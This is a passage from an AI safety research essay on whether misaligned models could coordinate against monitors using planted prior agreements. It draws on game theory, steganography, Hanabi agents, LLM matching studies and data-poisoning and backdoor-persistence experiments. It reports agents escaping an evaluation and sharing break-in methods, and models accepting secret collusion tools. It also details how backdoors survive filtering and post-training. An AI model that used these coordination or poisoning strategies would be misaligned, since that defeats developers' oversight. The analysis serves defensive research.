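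A planted timing rule would remove the independence. If the rule selected one occasion, as the moon formula selected one low bidder, the chance of exactly one attack could in principle rise to 100%. The harm might rise much less, because if the monitoring catches 99% of individual attacks, a single attack will almost always fail and the two maxima will stay close together.

Anthropic accepts that the origin of misalignment matters to its own safeguards. It says its monitoring relies significantly on keeping weaknesses secret, and would therefore be somewhat less effective against data poisoning by a competent human adversary or by an earlier Claude model with the relevant information. The poisoned data might include detailed instructions on which actions to take and how to coordinate them. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that anyone would try to give Mythos Preview this kind of information.

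### When the two maxima are close

A test over C comes closer to the worst case if the testers write the strategy themselves. The models then only have to follow it, because the prompt contains what an attacker would have trained into them. Redwood Research describes a control evaluation as one in which a red team (people who play the attacker) controls the untrusted model. Some published evaluations let testers supply the strategy. In one, Anthropic's monitoring almost never flagged an outside tester's best strategy but flagged nearly all the attacks that models generated.

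The claim that current tests allow only on-the-spot coordination is therefore too broad. It does hold for tests that put models together and watch for collusion. Anthropic ran a few small tests of this kind, in which a model acting as a monitor could overlook bad behaviour by another instance of itself. Anthropic saw nothing concerning, but says that a model wrote the scenarios, that they were probably not very realistic, and that the grading was largely automatic. Unlike a control evaluation, these tests also did not assume that the models had bad intentions.

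Letting testers write an attack also doesn't guarantee that the test includes a coordination scheme. If the monitor works honestly, the testers have scripted only one of the two parties. To represent a planted scheme, they would have to script the monitor's part too.

Even with both parts written, instructions in a prompt may be a poor substitute for training. A model that has only just read the rules of a code might make mistakes that a model practised in it would not. A monitor may also be able to read the instructions, unless the testers hide them from it. And the testers may be less inventive than a real attacker, so that they measure only the best strategy they thought of.

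Banerjee and Aarne propose exercises in which red teams try to compromise models, starting with full access to the system, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time, then losing some of these advantages in each later round. If testers did the same for coordination, the fall in harm between rounds would roughly show how much each advantage added to the harm.

The maxima may also be close if capable models can find a strategy nearly as good as a designer's without help. The gap should then shrink as models improve, although Anthropic's monitoring result suggests that it was still wide in early 2026. Anthropic says Mythos Preview would be unlikely to exploit the known weaknesses because it doesn't know about them and gets no feedback that would let it improve its attempts. A designer who can rehearse against the safeguards may have both that knowledge and that feedback. But the test concerned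 attacks on a monitor, and models might be better or worse at finding a partner, so researchers have to measure that separately.

### Prior agreement without a designer

Naturally misaligned models may begin with something close to a prior agreement, even though nobody planted one. The comparison so far has assumed that they start out sharing only a harmful goal.

Instances of the same model have identical weights, so they tend to make the same choice in the same situation. Each can predict another's choice by considering what it would do itself, which gives them a better focal point than two unrelated models would have. But the developer has the same weights and can run the model in that situation as often as needed to see what the model chooses. These runs won't reveal how the model responds to a planted mark unless the developer happens to include the mark.

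Models from different companies may also have been trained on the same text, since much of their training data is public, and some of it may describe how AI systems could collude. Anthropic withheld details of weaknesses in its monitoring from the public version of its risk report, partly to keep them out of future training data. If such details became public, several models might learn the same strategy without anyone intending it, although defenders could read the same text.

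Shared memory comes closest to a planted scheme. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026) describes an AI system that is largely benign when released. It passes its audits without hiding anything, because a harmful goal appears only in rare situations, such as an unusually ambitious task in the real world. An instance that acquires a long-term goal then has a reason to spread it to other instances, which could help achieve it. It might do so through shared code, memory files or other instances' standing instructions. Those instances could end up with a common goal, and perhaps a common plan, that did not appear in any test before release.

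Redwood Research considers the spread of a trait after release the most plausible way for a model to become consistently hostile to its developer in the near future. It requires less capability than hiding a harmful goal throughout training and testing. Redwood still considers it quite unlikely with current models, which are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. Its example of such spread is a period when xAI's Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X.

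More recent evidence comes from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals*, a post by a research fellow working with staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that agents in separate runs used code repositories and public message boards to share ways of breaking into systems. The agents found these meeting points during the evaluation, but a designer could have supplied them beforehand.

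The earlier work a model inherits can also change how it behaves. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, describes how the UK institute tested whether leading models would sabotage research. None did so unprompted. But when the record of earlier work in its prompt already contained sabotage, Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time. Every model recognised these records as tests when asked, so the rate might differ in real use. Still, the result suggests that a test can miss part of C if its prompts never include earlier sabotage.

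Testers may find it difficult to reproduce the long chain of events that determined which of a model's memories survived. Redwood Research points out that an artificial memory could be as large as a real one and still lack that history.

When a goal or plan spreads through shared memory, defenders nevertheless have a chance to catch it, because it has to travel between instances while they are in use. They don't have that chance with a planted scheme, which is already in the models when they start work. Anthropic argues that employees or automated monitors see the text in most of the available channels, so somebody would probably notice a large amount of unusual information spreading to hundreds of instances over a few days. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* accepts that the spread has to pass through observable channels, but says that developers do not watch all of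 them and very likely never will. Some future memories might also be in a form that people cannot read.

Origin also affects what a developer should do after the safeguards have stopped an attack. According to *The Misattribution Gap* (2026), misalignment that emerges without explicit training can look identical to behaviour caused by instructions that an attacker planted in an AI agent's memory. The usual response to misalignment is to probe the model for further bad behaviour, examine its internal activity and retrain it. These steps leave the planted instructions in memory, so the retrained model may follow them again.

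## How much prior agreement adds

In a matching game, two parties each pick one of *n* options without communicating, and they succeed only if they pick the same one. This is a simplified version of the problem two AI models face when they have to find a meeting point, a time or a code word on the spot. If nothing distinguishes the options, each party can only pick at random, so their chance of success is 1 in *n*. With 1,000 options, they succeed once in 1,000 attempts on average, but if they agreed on an option beforehand, they succeed every time.

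Usually some options attract more choices than others. Let *qᵢ* be the probability that a party picks option *i*, and suppose that both parties have the same probabilities and choose independently. They both pick option *i* with probability *qᵢ*², so the chance that they meet somewhere is the sum over all the options:

**P(meet) = Σ *qᵢ*²**

Suppose both parties have the same favourite option, and each picks it half the time and spreads its other choices evenly over the remaining 999. The chance that they match is 0.5² + 999 × (0.5/999)², or about 0.25. If each picks the favourite 90% of the time, the chance rises to about 0.81. A prior agreement therefore makes success 1,000 times as likely when no option stands out, 4 times as likely with a 50% favourite, and only about 1.2 times as likely with a 90% favourite.

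Coordination on the spot can go much worse than this if the parties have different favourites. If one picks option A 90% of the time and the other picks option B 90% of the time, they match about once in 5,000 attempts, which is worse than picking at random. A scheme may also need several matches, such as a signal, a time and a place. Two models with an independent 81% chance of matching on each will match on all three only 53% of the time. With a 25% chance on each, they succeed less than 2% of the time.

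Repeated attempts help the parties. With a 25% chance per attempt, they have a 94% chance of meeting at least once in ten independent attempts. But this assumes that failure has no consequences, and a monitor that notices one failed attempt may prevent the rest.

### What a defender can predict

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). One of his best-known problems is about two people who lose each other in New York. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (2005), he ran classroom experiments with his students and found that people reached focal points more often than theory predicted.

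*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) explains why game theory doesn't fully account for how people coordinate. Suppose two people win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Every matching pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither person would gain by changing only their own choice. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer 50 to 37, yet people often pick 1, 50 or 100. An option may stand out because it is the only one of its kind, in the middle, or the largest or smallest.

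A defender can often predict a focal point too. If the parties are copies of one model, the defender can run it a hundred times to estimate roughly which option they choose most often. The table shows what happens in the matching game if the defender can watch only one option and picks the one the parties are most likely to choose.

| How the parties choose among 1,000 options | Chance that they meet | Chance that they meet where nobody is watching |
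|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Each picks one option 50% of the time | 25% | 0.025% |
| Each picks one option 90% of the time | 81% | 0.001% |
| They agreed on a random option in secret | 100% | 99.9% |

A strong focal point makes the parties more likely to meet but less likely to meet unobserved, because nearly all their meetings happen at the option the defender is watching. Only the secret agreement makes them likely to meet and to do so unobserved. Prior agreement can therefore greatly increase the chance of meeting unobserved even when it adds little to the overall chance of meeting.

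Two models might infer that the obvious option is being watched and avoid it. They would then have to guess which other option to use, and the defender could run the model with a warning that the obvious option is watched to see which one it picks instead.

The calculation assumes that the defender knows what the models are choosing between. In practice, the choice might be buried in a long programming task, and the defender might never think to sample it. If the model picked the planted option every time anyone asked, sampling would expose it, so the designer would have to tie the choice to a trigger.

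### Clocks and unreliable messages

Parties that can communicate may still have trouble acting at the same time. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, analyse this with the coordinated attack problem. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no initial plan. They communicate only through a messenger, who might get lost or be captured, and neither will attack unless sure the other will too.

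General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. A can't tell whether it arrived, so A will not attack without an acknowledgement. General B sends one but can't tell whether it arrived, and knows that A will not attack without it. B therefore needs an acknowledgement of the acknowledgement, and so on.

No number of messages is enough. Suppose a plan worked with *k* + 1 messages. Whoever sent the last one would have to attack without knowing whether it had arrived, so the other general would have to attack even if it had not. The last message would then be unnecessary, and *k* messages would be enough. We can repeat this argument until no messages are left, but then B has never heard of the plan. The generals therefore never attack, even when every message gets through.

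The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one step to this sequence, but a guaranteed joint attack requires every step. Halpern and Moses prove that when messages might not arrive, sending them cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become common knowledge anyway.

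The generals can overcome this obstacle if they share a clock and agreed on a time to attack before they separated. If both can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock, whether or not any messenger arrived. If they had already agreed to attack at five, they would need no messages. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that the problem assumes the generals have no initial plans, and a prior agreement removes that assumption.

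Halpern and Moses also describe how people can share common knowledge simply by belonging to a group. For example, the meaning of a red light is common knowledge among licensed drivers. Their example for computers is information that somebody "inserted into" the processors before they joined the system. A planted timing rule is information of this kind. Parties whose clocks differ slightly can still be sure of acting within a short interval of each other. If the models have no clock, the rule can use any event that both of them observe.

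Giving each party the information separately may not be enough. In another of Halpern and Moses's puzzles, a father's public announcement helps a group of children work out which of them have muddy foreheads. Telling each child the same thing in private, without the others noticing, would not help. Similarly, a designer might train the same timing rule into two models without giving either one evidence that the other has it. A model that weighs the risk of acting alone might then hold back. But if both models simply follow the rule, they will act together anyway.

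The impossibility result applies only to generals who insist on certainty. Halpern and Moses note that the generals can make a joint attack very likely, given suitable assumptions about how often messages get through. Suppose each messenger has a 10% chance of getting lost. If A sends three with the same order and attacks regardless, B receives at least one of them 99.9% of the time. Messages between AI models in the same system usually arrive, so unreliable delivery is probably a minor obstacle. The greater risk is that a monitor reads the messages, and models that have agreed in advance when to act have fewer messages to send.

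### Shared signals and shared keys

A signal that both parties can see also helps when they disagree about which option is better. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses a standard game of this kind as one of its tests. Two players choose between A and B. If both choose A, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 7. If both choose B, the scores are reversed. If they choose differently, neither gets any points.

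If the players have no way to settle whose preference prevails, each may choose at random. The only random strategy that leaves neither with a reason to change is for each to pick its own favourite 10 times in 17. They then match only 48% of the time and average about 4.1 points each. If they can both see a coin toss and have agreed that heads means A and tails means B, they always match and average 8.5 points each. Neither has a reason to ignore the coin as long as the other follows it.

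The coin produces a correlated equilibrium, a concept the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a signal related to the others' signals, and no player can do better than by following its own. The players can receive different signals. For example, a mediator could tell each one privately what to do, provided the players know how the mediator chooses.

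The electrical equipment manufacturers' moon formula did much the same for firms that would each have preferred to win every time. Buyers could see the moon too, but they didn't have the rule that connected it to the bids. A planted scheme can likewise use a public event, because only the event's meaning has to be secret.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) gives the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem with several possible solutions. Driving on the left is an example, since it would work just as well if everyone drove on the right.

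The theory of steganography makes the role of a shared secret more explicit. In the prisoners' problem, described by the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons in 1983, two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads their messages and delivers only those that look harmless. Simmons assumes that the prisoners exchanged secret information before they went to their cells. Christian Cachin's 1998 theory also gives the two parties a secret key. The observer may know their method and what ordinary messages look like, but doesn't have the key. Cachin measures security by how closely messages with hidden content statistically resemble ordinary ones.

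In both cases, the receiver has something the observer lacks, even though both see the same text. Two copies of a model with no prior agreement don't have that advantage over a defender who can run a third copy. If the receiving copy can recover a hidden message, the defender's copy may be able to as well. A planted key could restore the receiver's advantage, at least until the defender found it.

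### Agents that fail with strangers

Researchers who train AI agents to play cooperative games have measured something close to the value of a prior agreement. Much of their work uses Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank and try to play the cards in the right order, for a maximum score of 25.

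The usual training method is self-play, in which agents practise with copies of themselves or a fixed partner. Partners that train together often develop private conventions. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a hint about blue cards that means the partner should play the card on the far left. Nobody chose this convention, but it works much like a planted code because both partners learned it before the game and an outsider did not.

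Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested how well such agents play with partners they have not trained with. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the neural network design and the random starting point, and then paired the agents with one another. Their own method, other-play, randomly relabels the card colours for each partner during training. A convention that depends on a particular colour then stops working, so the agents have less reason to learn it.

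| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an added task of predicting a card's status | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods produced nearly perfect play between training partners, but the standard agents scored almost nothing with unfamiliar partners. In one pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

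Most of the gap of more than 21 points disappeared when Hu and colleagues changed the training. Agents trained with both additions lost only 2 points with strangers. The agents also differed in design, so the lack of prior contact was not the only cause of the original gap. Another self-play agent scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their training's random seed.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The conventions that made self-play agents effective together did not help people who had not learned them.

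A simpler experiment in the same work shows how good reasoning can replace an agreement. Two players each choose one of ten levers and win 1 point if they choose the same one. If they cannot tell the levers apart, they win 0.1 points on average. Hu and colleagues then reduced the prize on one lever to 0.9 points. That lever is the best choice because it is the only one with its prize, while players who pick at random among the other nine average only about 0.11 points. Agents trained with other-play all chose the 0.9-point lever. Self-play agents earned the full point with their training partner but failed with partners they had not trained with. A prior agreement would add only 0.1 points for players who reason this way, but an observer who knows the prizes could predict their choice.

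Later work reduced the gap further but lowered scores between training partners. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) tested a method whose first stage teaches agents to read past moves only for their literal content, without conventions. In three-player Hanabi, these agents scored 20.52 with their training partners and 20.41 with unfamiliar partners. Other-play agents scored 23.98 and 17.36. Conventions therefore raised scores by about 3.5 points between training partners and lowered them by about 3 points between unfamiliar ones.

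Training agents together can also teach them to recognise their partners and treat strangers differently. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes how this can happen when researchers reward agents for playing well with their training partner and badly with others. The agents may learn a "handshake", a pattern of moves that identifies the partner. They then cooperate if they recognise it and sabotage the game if they don't. The researchers wanted different styles of play and regarded the handshakes as a nuisance.

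These agents are much simpler than language models and learned one game with fixed rules. Language models already share a great deal of information before anyone trains them to cooperate. The Hanabi scores show that prior coordination can matter enormously, but they are a poor guide to how much it would matter for two language models.

### Language models and focal points

Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 language models on harmless matching games and compared them with people in earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one game, the options were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. In the version closest to the matching game, the researchers told each player to choose the same option as an unseen partner. They ran each question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

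They scored the results with the coordination index, which is the chance that two randomly chosen players picked the same option. If *mⱼ* of *n* players picked option *j*, the index is Σ *mⱼ*(*mⱼ* − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1). This is Σ *qᵢ*² adjusted for a limited sample, so that no player is matched with itself. They then multiplied the index by the number of options, so on a question with five options, random choice scores about 1 and perfect agreement scores 5.

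When models could match only within their own family, Meta's Llama models averaged 2.24 on the Amsterdam questions and Alibaba's Qwen models averaged 1.92, against 1.85 for people. On the Nottingham questions, Llama averaged 2.50, Qwen 2.14 and people 2.18. For a five-option question, a score of 2.50 means two players match half the time. The models therefore matched much more often than chance, but far less often than they would with a prior agreement.

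Models matched less often across families than within them. When the researchers pooled several families, people clearly outperformed the models on the Nottingham questions. Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) also found in *For Your Eyes Only* that isolated instances coordinated less well across model families. Two copies of one model may therefore need a prior agreement much less than two models from different companies do.

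Aharon and colleagues varied how much OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B reasoned before it answered, and found no clear improvement with more reasoning. The model often produced an elaborate argument and then picked the first option in the list. Two models following that rule would always choose the same option if they saw the list in the same order, but the researchers had shuffled it. This is some evidence that more reasoning alone won't close the gap. However, the main results come from open models that are no longer among the most capable, so today's leading models may do better.

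Shared instructions helped in some cases. On the question about times of the week, people who were trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models mostly split between two answers. The researchers then told the models that they were from Nottingham and were choosing with a person from there. This gave the models the same hint about how to choose without telling them which option to pick. With the hint, they picked Saturday night almost every time, and their score rose to 4.74, which means that two of them would match about 95% of the time.

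Advice to choose the most distinctive option worked less well and had little effect on average, perhaps because the models did not always agree on which option that was. But when the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, the advice made the models choose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, almost every time in some versions of the game. A rough rule can therefore replace an agreement if it points clearly to one option.

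### Models offered a ready-made scheme

Models that can coordinate may still decline to do so. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether models in a game would accept a secret advantage. In each four-player game, one player received an offer of either a private communication channel or a shared strategic hint, and could accept it and choose a partner. The tool became available only if the partner also accepted. The standard offer openly described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players.

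Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools, the channel and the hint, at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused them every time. But when the researchers described the same tools in neutral language, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted neutrally worded offers.

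The models' instructions to maximise their survival and points explain only part of this. When the researchers removed those instructions, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%, but it still accepted the channel every time. The acceptance rates of all eight open models did not change.

Models that were willing to cooperate did not always find a partner that would. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of the hint, but in 97% of cases it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, and Claude refused. Only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance. DeepSeek-R1 had the same problem and formed an alliance 5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually chose GPT-4.1 and formed an alliance 97% of the time. Here, the choice of partner mattered far more than the willingness to cooperate. A designer who planted the same scheme in two models could fix the choice of partner before the game began.

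The researchers then let four small open models play two games with the tools. In *Liar's Bar*, players bluff about the cards they put face down, and the next player may challenge the bluff. The allies' shared hint was to challenge their opponents and not each other. In *Cleanup*, players compete to collect apples but must keep a river clean so that the apples continue to grow. Allies coordinated against the other players, and the tools produced lasting differences in score.

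The shared hint is the closest thing in these studies to a planted scheme, because somebody outside the game gave both partners the same plan. But the models were offered the plan openly and could refuse it. A model with a planted response might not make any such decision, so a refusal in this experiment doesn't show how the model would behave after tampering. The benefit of the tools also doesn't show how much prior agreement adds, because the players without tools were competing individually rather than trying to form an alliance on the spot.

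### The comparison still missing

Models can also coordinate on a large scale with very little preparation. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents in the Hugging Face incident had worked together through an unsanctioned message board.

The most important comparison for safety tests is how often the same two models, on the same task and under the same monitor, succeed with a prior agreement and without one. None of these studies was designed to measure that difference. The Hanabi experiments compare play with training partners to play with strangers, but the agents are not language models and there is no monitor. Aharon and colleagues measure how well language models match without an agreement, also without a monitor. Zeng and Rudzicz provide a ready-made scheme but have no equivalent group of would-be allies that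 must invent one.

That comparison would measure part of the gap between the worst case a model can reach from its prompt and the worst case after someone has tampered with its training. A later section describes an experiment that could make the comparison. The results would have to include both how often the models coordinate and how often the monitor catches them. If two models already match 81% of the time without prior agreement, an agreement can raise that figure by at most 19 percentage points, but it could still let them go from being caught almost every time to almost never.

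## Whether a designer can plant a scheme that works and lasts

Two models can use a prior agreement only if both still have it when the time comes to act. Suppose a designer wants a working model to put a mark on harmful code, and a monitor to approve any code that carries the mark. Four things have to go right:

1. Each model has to learn its part from whatever material the designer got into its training.
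2. Each model has to play its part only on the intended occasions, because a response that appears at other times would show up in ordinary testing.
3. What the models learned has to survive the training that the developer carries out afterwards.
4. After separate training, the two models still have to respond to the same mark in ways that fit together.

Experiments show that language models learn simple hidden responses easily. The evidence on how long those responses last is mixed, and there is very little on whether two models can learn matching responses separately and then use them together.

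### How little poisoned text a model needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data to train each model to write gibberish whenever its input contained a certain trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

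In these experiments, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which would make the attack impractical for large models because they train on so much text.

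The pattern held in smaller tests with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. It also held in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. When Souly and colleagues taught a version of Llama to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

Gibberish is an easy response for a model to learn. It is still unknown whether more complex behaviour, such as harmful actions by an AI agent in specific contexts, needs more poisoned data. In the marked-code example, the monitor's part is nearly as simple as writing gibberish, since it only has to approve the code. The working model's part is harder, because it has to write a flaw that suits the program and then add the mark.

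### The filter arithmetic

Developers filter their training data, so an attacker has to plant more text than the model needs to see. The estimate by Banerjee and Aarne that a 99.9% effective filter might not be enough starts from the 250 documents. They assume 1,150 tokens per document (a token is a word or part of a word), which makes about 287,000 poisoned tokens. If a filter catches a fraction *r* of the poisoned text, the attacker has to plant *N* tokens for that many to get through:

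**N = 287,000 / (1 − *r*)**

A filter that catches 99% of the poisoned text raises the requirement to about 29 million tokens, and one that catches 99.9% raises it to 287 million. Even 287 million tokens would be only 0.00029% of the training data for a large model that Banerjee and Aarne imagine, which has 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens (20 per parameter).

Souly and colleagues give a higher average of 1,680 tokens per document. By their count, the model has to see 420,000 poisoned tokens, and the attacker has to plant 420 million. Either way, the attacker needs about 250,000 documents.

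The calculation rests on several assumptions, and some matter more than the token count:

- It assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a model about 385 times as large as any that Souly and colleagues trained.
- It applies the same catch rate to all poisoned text. Documents that teach the same response may resemble one another, so a filter that recognises one could catch nearly all of them. A designer who knows how the filter works could get nearly all of them through.
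- It assumes that the filter never discards clean text. If a filter wrongly removed 1% of it, the company would lose a trillion tokens, or about 3,500 clean tokens for every poisoned one it caught. A company might prefer a looser filter, which would help the attacker.
- It assumes that the company collects the attacker's documents and selects them for training.

The result is best read as a reason not to rely on filters alone. It is not an estimate of what an attack on a current model would require, and it covers only a simple backdoor that nobody has yet tried to train away.

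### What later training leaves behind

The best-known evidence that backdoors last comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, then put them through standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, reports that the hidden behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

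Later work suggests that the kind of training matters. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three openly available Qwen coding models, where it initially worked every time. They then trained the models as a developer might, first on examples of successful programming work and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing software problems.

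The table gives the share of triggered tests in which the backdoor still worked. The last two columns are for models where the attacker had strengthened the backdoor in advance so that it would survive.

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
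|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion parameters | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so one percentage point is one test. More fine-tuning on the same data further weakened the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate it.

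The strengthened backdoors support the claim that a designer gains from preparation. The attacker in this experiment never saw the developer's training data. Knowing only the kind of work the model would do and the software it would run in, the attacker raised the final success rate from 20% to 76% in one model.

The attacker also had a very large advantage because they supplied the whole model that the developer started from. Someone who plants documents on public websites has far less control. The tampering also cut the largest model's score on a standard set of programming tasks from 33.7% to 6.7%, and the score never recovered. A developer who compared the model with published results for the original would probably have noticed the drop.

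A backdoor that works 20% of the time may still be useful to an attacker who needs only one model, but it is much less useful in a scheme that needs two. Suppose the working model and the monitor each respond on 20% of the intended occasions, independently of each other. Both respond on 4% of occasions, but on 16% the working model acts and the monitor does not cover for it, so there are four exposed acts for every protected one. If each responds 76% of the time, both respond on 58% of occasions and the working model acts alone on 18%, so protected acts outnumber exposed ones by about three to one. The ratio could be better for the attacker if the same situations tend to trigger both models.

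Evidence is thinner for backdoors planted during pre-training, where outsiders have their best chance. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They did not test whether any of their pre-training backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that gibberish backdoors survived such training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. But the attacker in that study controlled 0.1% of the pre-training data, about 600 times the share that 250 documents made up of the data for the largest models in the 2025 experiment.

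To connect the two findings, researchers would have to plant a backdoor using a few hundred pre-training documents and show that it still works after full modern post-training.

### Poison that looks harmless

Filters are of little use if each piece of poisoned data looks innocent. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) summarise the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A "teacher" model instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers. The researchers remove anything that isn't a number and train a "student" model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* adds that a misaligned teacher passed on misalignment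 through its written reasoning, even after researchers had filtered out the obvious signs of it.

The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. When Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4o, the effect almost disappeared. This limits an attacker who wants to reach models from different companies, but it matters less within one company, where a working model and its monitor may well share a base model. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend special scrutiny of training data that a company generates with the model it is training.

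Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile even with a shared base model. In their experiments it appeared only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on, and not when they trained the whole model. It also depended on context. Wolves came up in about 50% of one student's answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% before any training. They found no effect in Llama 3.1. However, some of the most reliable results from Cloud and colleagues came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public, so it is unclear whether the same limits apply there.

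*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that the teacher and student don't need to share a base model. A teacher that favoured one subject (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) wrote short answers to ordinary questions, and the researchers filtered out every answer that seemed to refer to that subject. Students from other model families still picked up the attitude. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the subject as its favourite after training on data from Google's Gemma 3. Models trained on clean data almost never did.

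| Subject | After random removal of 10% of the data | After filtering by a model that knew about the attack | After another model reworded every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |

Results varied unpredictably between models. A Qwen student chose Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%. Llama 3.1, in which subliminal learning failed, chose Reagan 74% of the time.

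Draganov and colleagues found that this method's success depended on the poisoned share of the fine-tuning data, a constraint the 250-document attack avoids. At a 40% share, a set with 2,000 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000. In most of their experiments, all the data was poisoned. The filter arithmetic for the 250-document attack therefore doesn't apply here. An outside attacker would find it hard to supply a share like 40% of a company's fine-tuning data.

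The data may also look more suspicious as a whole than one example at a time. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, compared whole datasets with clean answers to the same questions and listed the words closest in meaning to the difference. The list included a word related to the hidden subject for 97% of the datasets when they had clean answers from the same teacher, and for 57% without such answers. All these datasets were fully poisoned and had a single subject, so a real case might be harder to detect. A planted signal might also have no subject for this method to find.

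These students acquired only an attitude, which Kwon considers far from a working loyalty. To show that the method could plant a coordination scheme, researchers would have to use it to make a model reliably take a chosen action during real work.

### Training that spreads too far

Training on a narrow task can change a model much more widely than the trainer intended. According to Draganov and colleagues, Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that training on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned, an effect called emergent misalignment. In related work, training on facts about Hitler led a model to adopt a Hitler persona.

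The side effects of training are a serious obstacle for the designer of a hidden scheme. A model trained to insert security flaws might also start giving hostile answers to ordinary questions. The developer could then see that something had gone wrong without knowing about a trigger or a partner. A monitor trained to approve marked code might become too lenient with all code, and would then do badly in routine tests of whether it catches bad work.

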